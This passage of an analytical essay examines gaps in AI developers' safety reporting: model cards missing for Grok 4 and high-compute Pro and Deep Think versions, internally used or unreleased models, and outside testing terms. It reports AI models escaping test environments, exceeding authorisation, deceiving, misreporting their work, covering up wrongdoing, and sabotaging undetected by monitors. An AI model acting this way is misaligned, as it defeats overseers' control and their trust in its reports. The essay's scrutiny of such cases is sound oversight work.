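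The argument sometimes fails even for capabilities. For its GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini on simulated attacks on computer networks. The smaller model did noticeably better and, with hints, became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically spent less time on each task. Neither model reached OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, so the result did not change the safeguards. It would have mattered more if the larger model had been just below the threshold.

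### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card or a promise of one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described asking the company whether a card existed or would appear and getting no reply. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones, which included a promise to be open about risk assessments.

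Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, rejected the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability tests but gave no results. In Dye's model of disclosure, such a statement makes silence look worse, because outsiders can no longer assume that the company has no results to report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

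Grok 4 was also among the strongest models of its time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares several models on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Grok 4 beat both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the tests.

The model was capable, but it had visible behavioural problems and no safety report. Users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and an earlier version had praised Hitler days before Nolan's article.

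But there is reason to doubt that xAI withheld the card to hide these faults. The faults were already public, and xAI had acknowledged them and published the changes it made to the model's instructions. Nolan also noted that xAI had not disclosed safety tests for earlier versions of Grok, so it was not singling out a riskier model.

The first independent figures on Grok 4's knowledge of dangerous biology came out in a competitor's document. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, had included Grok 4 in the tests it ran for OpenAI's GPT-5 card:

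| Test | Grok 4 | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 45.8% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Human pathogens | 51.4% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 51.7% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-class biology | 37.4% | 44.1% | 47.6% |

Grok 4 scored about as high on biological knowledge as two models with published cards, so the missing card did not conceal an unusual level of such knowledge. The scores don't measure how well Grok 4's safeguards worked, which Marks had also asked about. xAI published a model card later in August, about six weeks after the release.

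### High-compute versions of tested models

Companies also sell versions of their models that use much more computing power on each question, such as OpenAI's Pro and Google's Deep Think versions. These are slower and more expensive than the ordinary versions but usually do better on hard problems. Several were released without safety results of their own.

OpenAI's Pro versions use parallel test-time compute, which means that the system works on several attempts at a question at once and draws its answer from them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, and the system always recognises a correct one, its chance of success is:

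1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If the system chose an attempt at random, the chance would stay at 20%. Real systems fall somewhere in between, because their attempts tend to share the same mistakes and they can't always identify the right one. The underlying model is the same in every case, so its own score is a weak guide to how much better the whole system will do.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to o3's system card, saying that both used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, objected that people say "system card" because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

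Two months later, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in the GPT-5 card. It considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat those tests. But it ran its biology tests on Pro separately, because extra computing power can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the High threshold for biological risk. OpenAI treated both versions as High, so Pro received the same biological safeguards whatever its score.

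OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. The system card it published for the March release covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the ordinary version. Two AI safety researchers then argued publicly that OpenAI had released probably the world's best system for several risky kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks, without publishing any safety test results for it.

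They had noticed the problem by accident. While preparing to test a different model, they mistakenly spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2. Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. They looked for an official result to compare it with and found none. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had led the field in some sensitive biology tasks for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026.

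They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters for weapons-related content, also covered it. They worried that outsiders would underestimate what the best available systems could do. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested Pro privately, but would have bet a significant sum that any such tests were less thorough than those in the Thinking card.

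Readers soon pointed out OpenAI's earlier explanations for o3-pro and GPT-5, and the two researchers corrected their article. They acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had already criticised it, and that Pro was probably the ordinary model with extra systems built around it. They still recommended that a small independent team quickly test such systems after release. The correction weakens the accusation considerably, because OpenAI had published tests of the underlying model and left out only evidence of how much the extra computing power added.

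### Whether a tested model needs testing again

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the companies' approach during a similar controversy over Google's Deep Think. He argued that anyone willing to pay can build a system around an ordinary model and use even more computing power than Deep Think does, so the danger begins with the ordinary model's release. He wanted developers to measure what a model can do with a large budget, such as $1,000 per problem, before releasing any version of it. He thought a later high-compute version would then add convenience but little risk.

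Critics answered that convenience matters, because few people with bad intentions could build a good system of this kind, but many could pay for a subscription. OpenAI may also build a better system than outsiders can, because it hides the model's full reasoning from customers. Their systems have to choose between finished answers, while OpenAI's could compare the reasoning behind them.

Much of the dispute is about whether the tests of the ordinary model already allow for many attempts. OpenAI's hacking tests do, at least partly. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 93% on that measure, more than the ten-attempt system in the earlier example.

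This works well for hacking because the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that the attack worked. Biology has no such quick check, since testing a protocol may take weeks in a laboratory. A system that is good at choosing between protocols could therefore help a person with little expertise much more than many untested answers would. OpenAI's decision to test the Pro version separately on biology makes sense for this reason as well as for the one it gave.

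Extra attempts could also make harmful answers more or less common, and it is hard to predict which. Suppose the ordinary model fails to refuse a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the Pro system makes ten independent attempts. The Pro system would give a harmful answer 9.6% of the time if it always preferred a detailed answer to a refusal, and almost never if it always preferred a refusal. Calling the ordinary model's refusal rate a strong proxy assumes that the selection step makes little difference, which a fairly inexpensive test could check.

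OpenAI published some direct evidence on the Pro question in April 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company again treated the ordinary model's results as strong proxies, but it said that it tests Pro separately when the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. It included a few of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
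| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | below 80%, excluding refusals | below 80%, excluding refusals | 81.67% |

On the biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, a gain about five times as large as the one from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further if a score jumped by 30%. It measured the jump in percentage points, so Pro's 8.3-point gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was far below the threshold. As a relative increase, the same gain is about 27%.

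The benchmark for the second test is 80%, the score that a group of experts reached by consensus. Only Pro exceeded that score, by a small margin. OpenAI left Pro's result out of the chart and mentioned it in a sentence underneath, so a reader who looked only at the chart would have concluded that no model had reached the expert level.

These results support the critics' main point, since the ordinary version's biology scores did not always closely predict the Pro version's. They also count against the idea that OpenAI hides such results on principle, because the company published them. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High for biology, so a somewhat better score for Pro would not have changed its category unless it came close to Critical.

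The card still covers Pro unevenly. OpenAI did not run its hacking challenges on Pro, because GPT-5.5 had already scored close to the maximum. It did test both versions on flaws in web applications, and both did slightly better than earlier models. The card reports results for simulated network attacks only for the ordinary version.

### What Google published about Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 and advertised high scores, including 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It published no safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, asked whether he had missed the system card. He warned that criticizing companies that disclose risks, but not those that publish nothing, would create bad incentives.

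After correcting an earlier statement, Google said the upgrade had not triggered any requirements under its Frontier Safety Framework. It said it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share the results soon. Unlike OpenAI in its explanation for o3-pro, Google claimed to have results for the high-compute version itself, so outsiders could check whether it shared them.

It did so later that month in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google described a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode, and it reported these findings:

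- **Weapons:** Deep Think gave accurate and usable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but not enough help with the critical stages of building a weapon to reach Google's alert threshold.
- **Cyberattacks:** Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the more serious critical level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost, and it showed no greater ability even with a lot of computing power.
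- **AI research:** Deep Think scored 1.27 on a set of research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It cut the running time of one program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for a human expert's solution. Its average was still below the alert threshold.
- **Misalignment:** Deep Think succeeded almost every time on three tests of how well a model understands its own situation, including how closely people are overseeing it. No other model had solved them consistently. Google did not raise an alert because the results on other tests were uneven.

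The hacking result fits Brown's view that a high-compute version isn't necessarily more dangerous, but OpenAI's biochemistry result is evidence against it. The effect of extra compute seems to depend on the company's system and the kind of risk, which is a good reason to test each new version for the risks it might affect.

Google may have delayed the results for a commercial reason. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, reported that the upgraded Deep Think shared its technical foundation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced. A detailed safety report on Deep Think could have revealed the new model early. Google has not given this explanation, and it would not excuse the delay, since Google could have held back Deep Think until the safety report was ready.

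In the published report, Google gave only a short paragraph on each kind of risk and referred readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for more about its methods. In November 2026, Google's index of model cards still had no separate entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think, so someone searching by name could wrongly conclude that Google had published nothing.

### Risky models with prompt reports

By contrast, Google published the model card for an earlier version of the same product, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on the day of its release, 1 August 2025. In the card, Google DeepMind reported that the model had enough knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach the early alert threshold. Reaching that threshold is a warning that a model may be nearing the point where it could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

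Google said it needed more study of whether the model had reached that point, and it added safeguards in the meantime. It withheld details of the scenarios to prevent misuse but published the conclusion, which suggests it was worried about attackers rather than its reputation.

Google said it ran a full set of tests because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had trained Deep Think further with new methods, so it could not have described the product as an old model with more computing power. The model card also reported less serious failings, such as Deep Think refusing harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

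Google published the more alarming of its two Deep Think reports on time and the more reassuring one late, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were hiding its worst results. Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, and Google may have become less open between August and February for other reasons.

GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case of a company announcing bad news. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. In a later update, OpenAI promised to publish a system card at launch, and it did so, with the Critical rating at the top.

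OpenAI had its own reasons to disclose Astra's rating. The rating required stricter controls on how OpenAI's staff used the model, and the company planned to restrict customers' access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It would have struggled to explain those restrictions without mentioning the rating. OpenAI also used Astra's dangerous abilities to market it. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Disclosure of the rating is therefore weaker evidence of how developers treat bad results on misbehaviour.

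Even so, OpenAI disclosed in its launch-day summary that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors when testers told it to try. That finding has little marketing value, and it bears directly on whether people can trust the other results.

OpenAI added some of the caveats after launch. It had announced that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. Six days later, OpenAI revised the card to explain more clearly how such tests related to Astra's training, and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. It later corrected some of Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. OpenAI has also been accused of breaching California law over the release.

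Whether GPT-6 Astra led its field depends on the measure. OpenAI called it the world's most intelligent model, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of ability. OpenAI has continued to publish system cards for its flagship models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

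### How the cases compare

| Model and release date | Did it lead its field? | Reason given for the gap | Public at launch | Published later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, Feb 2025 | A specialised agent | None reported | No card | Card, weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | Yes, according to Google | Report "forthcoming" | No card | Safety results, weeks later |
| GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | No | Not a frontier model | No card | Some results on a web page |
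| o3-pro, June 2025 | Strongest version of o3 | Same model as o3 | Card for o3 | No separate card known |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | On some tests | None | No card | Card, about six weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Aug 2025 | Yes, on Google's four tests | No gap | Own card, with an early alert | – |
| GPT-5 Pro, Aug 2025 | Strongest version of GPT-5 | Same model as gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5 card; biology tests run on Pro | – |
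| GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | Probably, in some biology tasks | None specific to this version | No results for Pro | No separate card known |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade, Feb 2026 | On some reasoning tests | Framework did not require a report | No safety results | Results in another model's card, the same month |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | Probably, in several fields | None specific to this version | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | No separate card known |
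| GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 2026 | Strongest version of GPT-5.5 | Same model as GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 card, with some Pro results | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | On some tests | No gap | Full card, with a Critical rating | Corrections and additions |

OpenAI's Pro versions best fit the claim that riskier models get thinner documentation, if risk means capability. Each Pro version has an ordinary counterpart built on the same model. In all five pairs, OpenAI published fuller results for the ordinary version, which is less capable.

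OpenAI generally tests the underlying model and treats the Pro version as an extension of it. This would produce the same gap even if Pro were perfectly safe, so the pairs don't show that OpenAI withheld results because of the risk. OpenAI says that under this rule it also tests Pro more when the stakes are higher. This is hard to check for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, because OpenAI did not say whether it had tested them separately.

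Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade fit the claim less well. All three were powerful models released without a safety report, but their developers published results within weeks. GPT-4.1 contradicts the claim because it was a less capable model, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Astra contradict it because their developers promptly published alarming results. No internal document or employee statement in any of the 12 cases shows that a company held back a report because of its findings.

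The table can't show how often developers omit safety reports for risky models, because the releases in it are not a representative sample. Most of them became well known because someone complained, and people complain mostly about famous models. Suppose a company released ten flagship models and 40 smaller ones, and randomly omitted the safety report for one in five of each, or two flagships and eight smaller models. If journalists noticed both flagship omissions but only one of the others, two thirds of the known omissions would involve flagships, even though the company omitted reports at the same rate for both groups.

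Safety reports that arrive on time rarely make news, so a list of memorable cases would probably omit the eight flagship models with cards. Adding Astra and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think does not correct for this, because their cards attracted attention for their striking results. Cards published on the day of release with ordinary results would still be the most likely to be missing.

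## Models used inside companies or held back from release

All the releases compared so far reached customers, which gave journalists a reason to ask for a safety report. Journalists may not ask for one if a model never goes on sale, and the White House commitments of 2023 do not cover such a model. A company that judges a model too risky to sell may never write a model card for it, even while its own staff use it every day.

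Researchers call a company's own use of its AI models internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can be dangerous even if no customer uses the model. The model may write the code that trains its successors, generate their training data and help with safety research. If it had the wrong aims, it could tamper with any of these, and anyone who stole it would get the company's best work.

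Models under testing can also harm people outside the company. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### A gap that nobody intended

Suppose a company builds ten models with safety scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. It releases every model that scores above 20 and publishes an honest card for each. The eight released models average 60, while the two it holds back have no cards and average 10. In the comparison of pairs described earlier, the model without a card would be the riskier in all 16 pairs. The company's riskier models are more likely to lack cards, even though it withheld no card because of how it would look.

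Stricter release standards strengthen the pattern. If the company released only models that scored above 40, it would publish cards for six models, which average 70, and leave the other four, which average 20, undocumented. Its customers would be safer, but the number of poor models the public knows nothing about would rise from two to four.

However, many unreleased models are probably unremarkable. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If the company in the example also had 20 experimental models with an average score of 50, its 22 undocumented models would average about 46, much closer to the 60 of the released ones, even though they would still include the two worst models. A short list of the models that staff use widely or that the company held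 back over safety would therefore be more useful than a long list of unreleased models.

Researchers studying selective disclosure should compare released models only with other released models. Otherwise they will mistake a cautious release policy for concealment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic for the first time published a system card for a model it was not putting on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It documented the model anyway because it wanted to learn from it while preparing later models for general release.

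The card is more than 240 pages long and includes unflattering results. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, meaning that it came closest to behaving as the company intended. But early internal versions had taken reckless actions, and one section of the card describes cases in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing. Anthropic also admitted that it had found problems in its safety processes after staff began using the model. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, and published a separate report on that risk.

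Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to restrict the model, according to a footnote in the system card. The framework calls for a published discussion of risk when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. That discussion does not have to be a system card or as long as this one.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. This was the first time it had held such a review before widespread internal use of a model. The public learned of the model 30 days later, when Fortune (2026) found descriptions of it in a data store that Anthropic had accidentally left open. Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The leak probably didn't force Anthropic to reveal the model's cybersecurity risks, because the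 data store already contained a draft announcement that described them as unprecedented.

Mythos Preview is an imperfect example of a model held back from release. Partners outside Anthropic were using it and needed to know what it could do. Logan Graham of Anthropic said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model's card also advertised exceptional abilities. Anthropic later released a version of the model to the public, as the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported.

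In August, Anthropic disclosed a model that it had no plans to release to anyone. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company described "Model 2" in a 186-page risk report, one of a series published every three to six months. Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and staff used both heavily for coding, for long tasks with little supervision and for generating data. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* had raised the possibility that companies would routinely keep their best models for internal use, and Model 2 fits that description. The public knows about it because Anthropic publishes risk reports even when it isn't launching a model.

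The August report also included unfavorable findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the other internal model in the report, Model 1, was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it trains "many" exploratory versions, but the report covers only two internal models, and outsiders have to trust the company's choice of which ones to discuss.

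### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but on 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had cancelled the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also used outside tools and services without asking, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

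Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users. Jain added that it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI was trying to make its models persistent without letting them exceed limits, and had not achieved that balance in this model.

No test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra appear to be public. OpenAI described the faults in words, without failure rates or a comparison with GPT-6 Astra that anyone could check. Some figures published that week are easy to misread. A day after the cancellation, OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same generation, which it presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gave these safety results beside an account of the shelved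 model:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | "Astra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The last column almost certainly refers to GPT-6 Astra, on sale since early September, because OpenAI used that model for comparison throughout its announcement.

OpenAI published figures on staying within limits for the model that passed, but only a verbal description for the model that failed. Few other cases fit the suspected pattern of selective disclosure so closely. Neither cost nor trade secrecy explains the missing figures well, since OpenAI had already run the tests and failure rates reveal few secrets. However, a company determined to hide the problem probably would not have told reporters which model had failed and how. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI writes system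 cards for products and no longer planned to make this model a product.

The missing scores became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, it had said that it would build future GPT-6 models on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version before the final stages of training. It also planned to investigate the cause of the faults and to train future models by rewarding the correct behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the GPT-6.2 card's summary, in which OpenAI acknowledged that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the problem or released models that were nearly as bad.

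It is also unclear whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A model could fall short of that bar and still be acceptable for internal work.

OpenAI had suspended some internal work shortly before the cancellation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an experimental model that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. OpenAI said that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not say publicly whether the suspension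 covered Astra or when staff could use Astra again.

### What OpenAI's cards reveal about internal use

The GPT-6 Astra card has a three-paragraph section on internal deployment. OpenAI's safety framework required it to guard against misuse and accidents even inside the company, because the model had hacking skills and could act alone. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools, and the monitoring system could page someone who could stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

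The section gives useful information about safeguards but no dates or figures. It leaves out when staff began using Astra, how many had access, how much of OpenAI's research code the model wrote and how often the monitors raised an alarm. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave, so it has detailed records of such work.

The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2 also has a section on internal deployment, which suggests that such sections are becoming routine, though they describe models the company has decided to sell. The same card calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI has deployed "externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the threshold earlier. If one did, the public learned of the capability only when OpenAI launched a product.

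### Warnings from staff about stronger models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether anyone could release them safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some of them described tests in which staff found the systems difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

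Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a debate among employees over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases despite the cost, IBTimes UK reported. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In the reported replies, neither spokesperson denied that the stronger models exist.

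This is the best evidence so far that the models with the least public documentation include some of the most dangerous ones. It comes from people with direct knowledge, and the number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the problem. But the sources are anonymous, and the reported accounts give no failure rates for comparing the unreleased models with public ones. The employees warned about the models' behaviour but did not accuse either company of suppressing a safety report, so their testimony does not establish a motive for the missing documents.

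Meanwhile, a mathematician at Anthropic used one of the company's unreleased models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These proofs show how capable the models are, but not whether they follow instructions. When a model has no card, its developer can still publicise its successes, while its failures stay internal unless staff disclose them.

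If Anthropic continues to publish a risk report at least every six months, the one after August's should appear by mid-February 2027. Readers can then check whether it covers the models that worried Anthropic's employees.

### A proposal for reporting on internal use

Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish regular reports on internal use, whether or not they are about to release anything. The reports would cover any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. Models on public sale would also count if staff used them for such work, because a company could otherwise exempt its main AI research assistant by selling it to a few customers.

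One proposal divides the information into four categories. The public would get a general account, while regulators or trusted outside testers would receive sensitive details in confidence.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | For the public | In confidence | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, relation to released models, share of computing power | Broad summaries, with some facts after a short delay | Precise computing figures and early news of a new model family | Revealing research strategy or encouraging a race |
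| Usage | Types of task, time spent working without human direction, human review of changes | General kinds of work | The specific training systems involved and the degree of autonomy | Revealing methods or attracting criticism |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat the safeguards, misalignment test scores | A redacted or general account | Details of monitors and known weaknesses | Helping attackers or a misaligned model evade them |
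| Governance | Prohibited uses, staff access, responses to bad behaviour | A general account of the rules | Who has access, and details of audits | Exposing poor internal controls |

Developers with limited time would start with four questions:

- What bad behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
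- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The internal deployment section of the GPT-6 Astra card describes the safeguards and part of the company's response to bad behaviour. It doesn't cover human review of changes to the training systems or how the abilities of unreleased models compare with those of public ones. That comparison would have been especially informative in November, and a company could give it in one sentence without revealing how it built its models.

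The proposal deals well with trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Explaining how a company trains a model to be honest gives an attacker little help, but publishing the exact design of a monitor might show an attacker how to avoid it. Auditors in other industries already exchange sensitive files through secure systems, so a developer could share the monitor's design the same way without publishing it. Companies have also published some of this material voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

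A confidential report spares a company bad publicity, but the company may still be embarrassed if a regulator concludes that its controls are inadequate. Charnock and colleagues concede this but argue that finding problems early is in the developer's interest. They also acknowledge that a company might avoid examining its own practices too closely if it had to disclose what it found. Polinsky and Shavell identified the same danger for product testing. Keeping outside reviews confidential could reduce that temptation, but the public would have to trust the reviewer.

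Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. On a fixed 90-day schedule alone, a model that staff began using at a random time would go unreported for 45 days on average, slightly longer than the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its card. Prompt reporting of a sudden jump in ability would therefore depend mostly on the requirement to report significant changes. But the developer would decide what counts as significant, and they leave a precise definition to future research. They also worry that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports.

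California already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish redacted versions, which would take little work once they had an inventory of their internal models. The inventory itself would be valuable because it would give anyone who saw it a nearly complete count of those models.

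The weakest part of the proposal is verification. Charnock and colleagues recognise that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine the model, but they think it has little incentive to do so because regulators could later hold a false written statement against it. That deterrent works only if someone outside the company eventually learns that the statement was false. Customers and independent testers often discover faults in a released model, but evidence of faults in an internal model may never leave the company.

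## Outside assessments and who controls their publication

Outside testers could supply the missing evidence about a model's faults, whether or not the model is on sale, but only if the developer gives them access. The developer usually chooses which version they test, when testing starts and how long it lasts. It also decides how much access they get, such as whether they can test a version without safeguards or read the model's written reasoning. Its contract with the testers determines who may publish or edit the findings. A developer with the right to block publication can hide a bad result. Testers may also miss a fault if the version they receive is unrepresentative or the test is very short.

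GPT-5.5 shows why it matters which version outsiders test. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against cyber misuse and that its own tests had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards it launched were effective.

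### The terms companies offer

For the 2025 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of one model from each of eight companies:

| Company | Named testers | Deepest access | Longest test period | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | Not given | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
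| OpenAI | Nine organisations | Version without safety training | 2–3 weeks | Testers need approval for pre-release tests, but not for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | None | Safety filters switched off | 3–5 weeks | Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | None | Version without safety training | Over 5 weeks | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
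| Z.ai | CAICT | Version without safety training | Not given | Testers may publish freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | – | – | – |

Google and xAI reported the longest test periods but named no testers, so outsiders can't ask the testers what they found. Z.ai's terms appear to give testers the most freedom to publish, but that freedom achieves little if testers don't use it, and CAICT anonymises most of its safety results. Several entries are also based on the companies' own survey answers.

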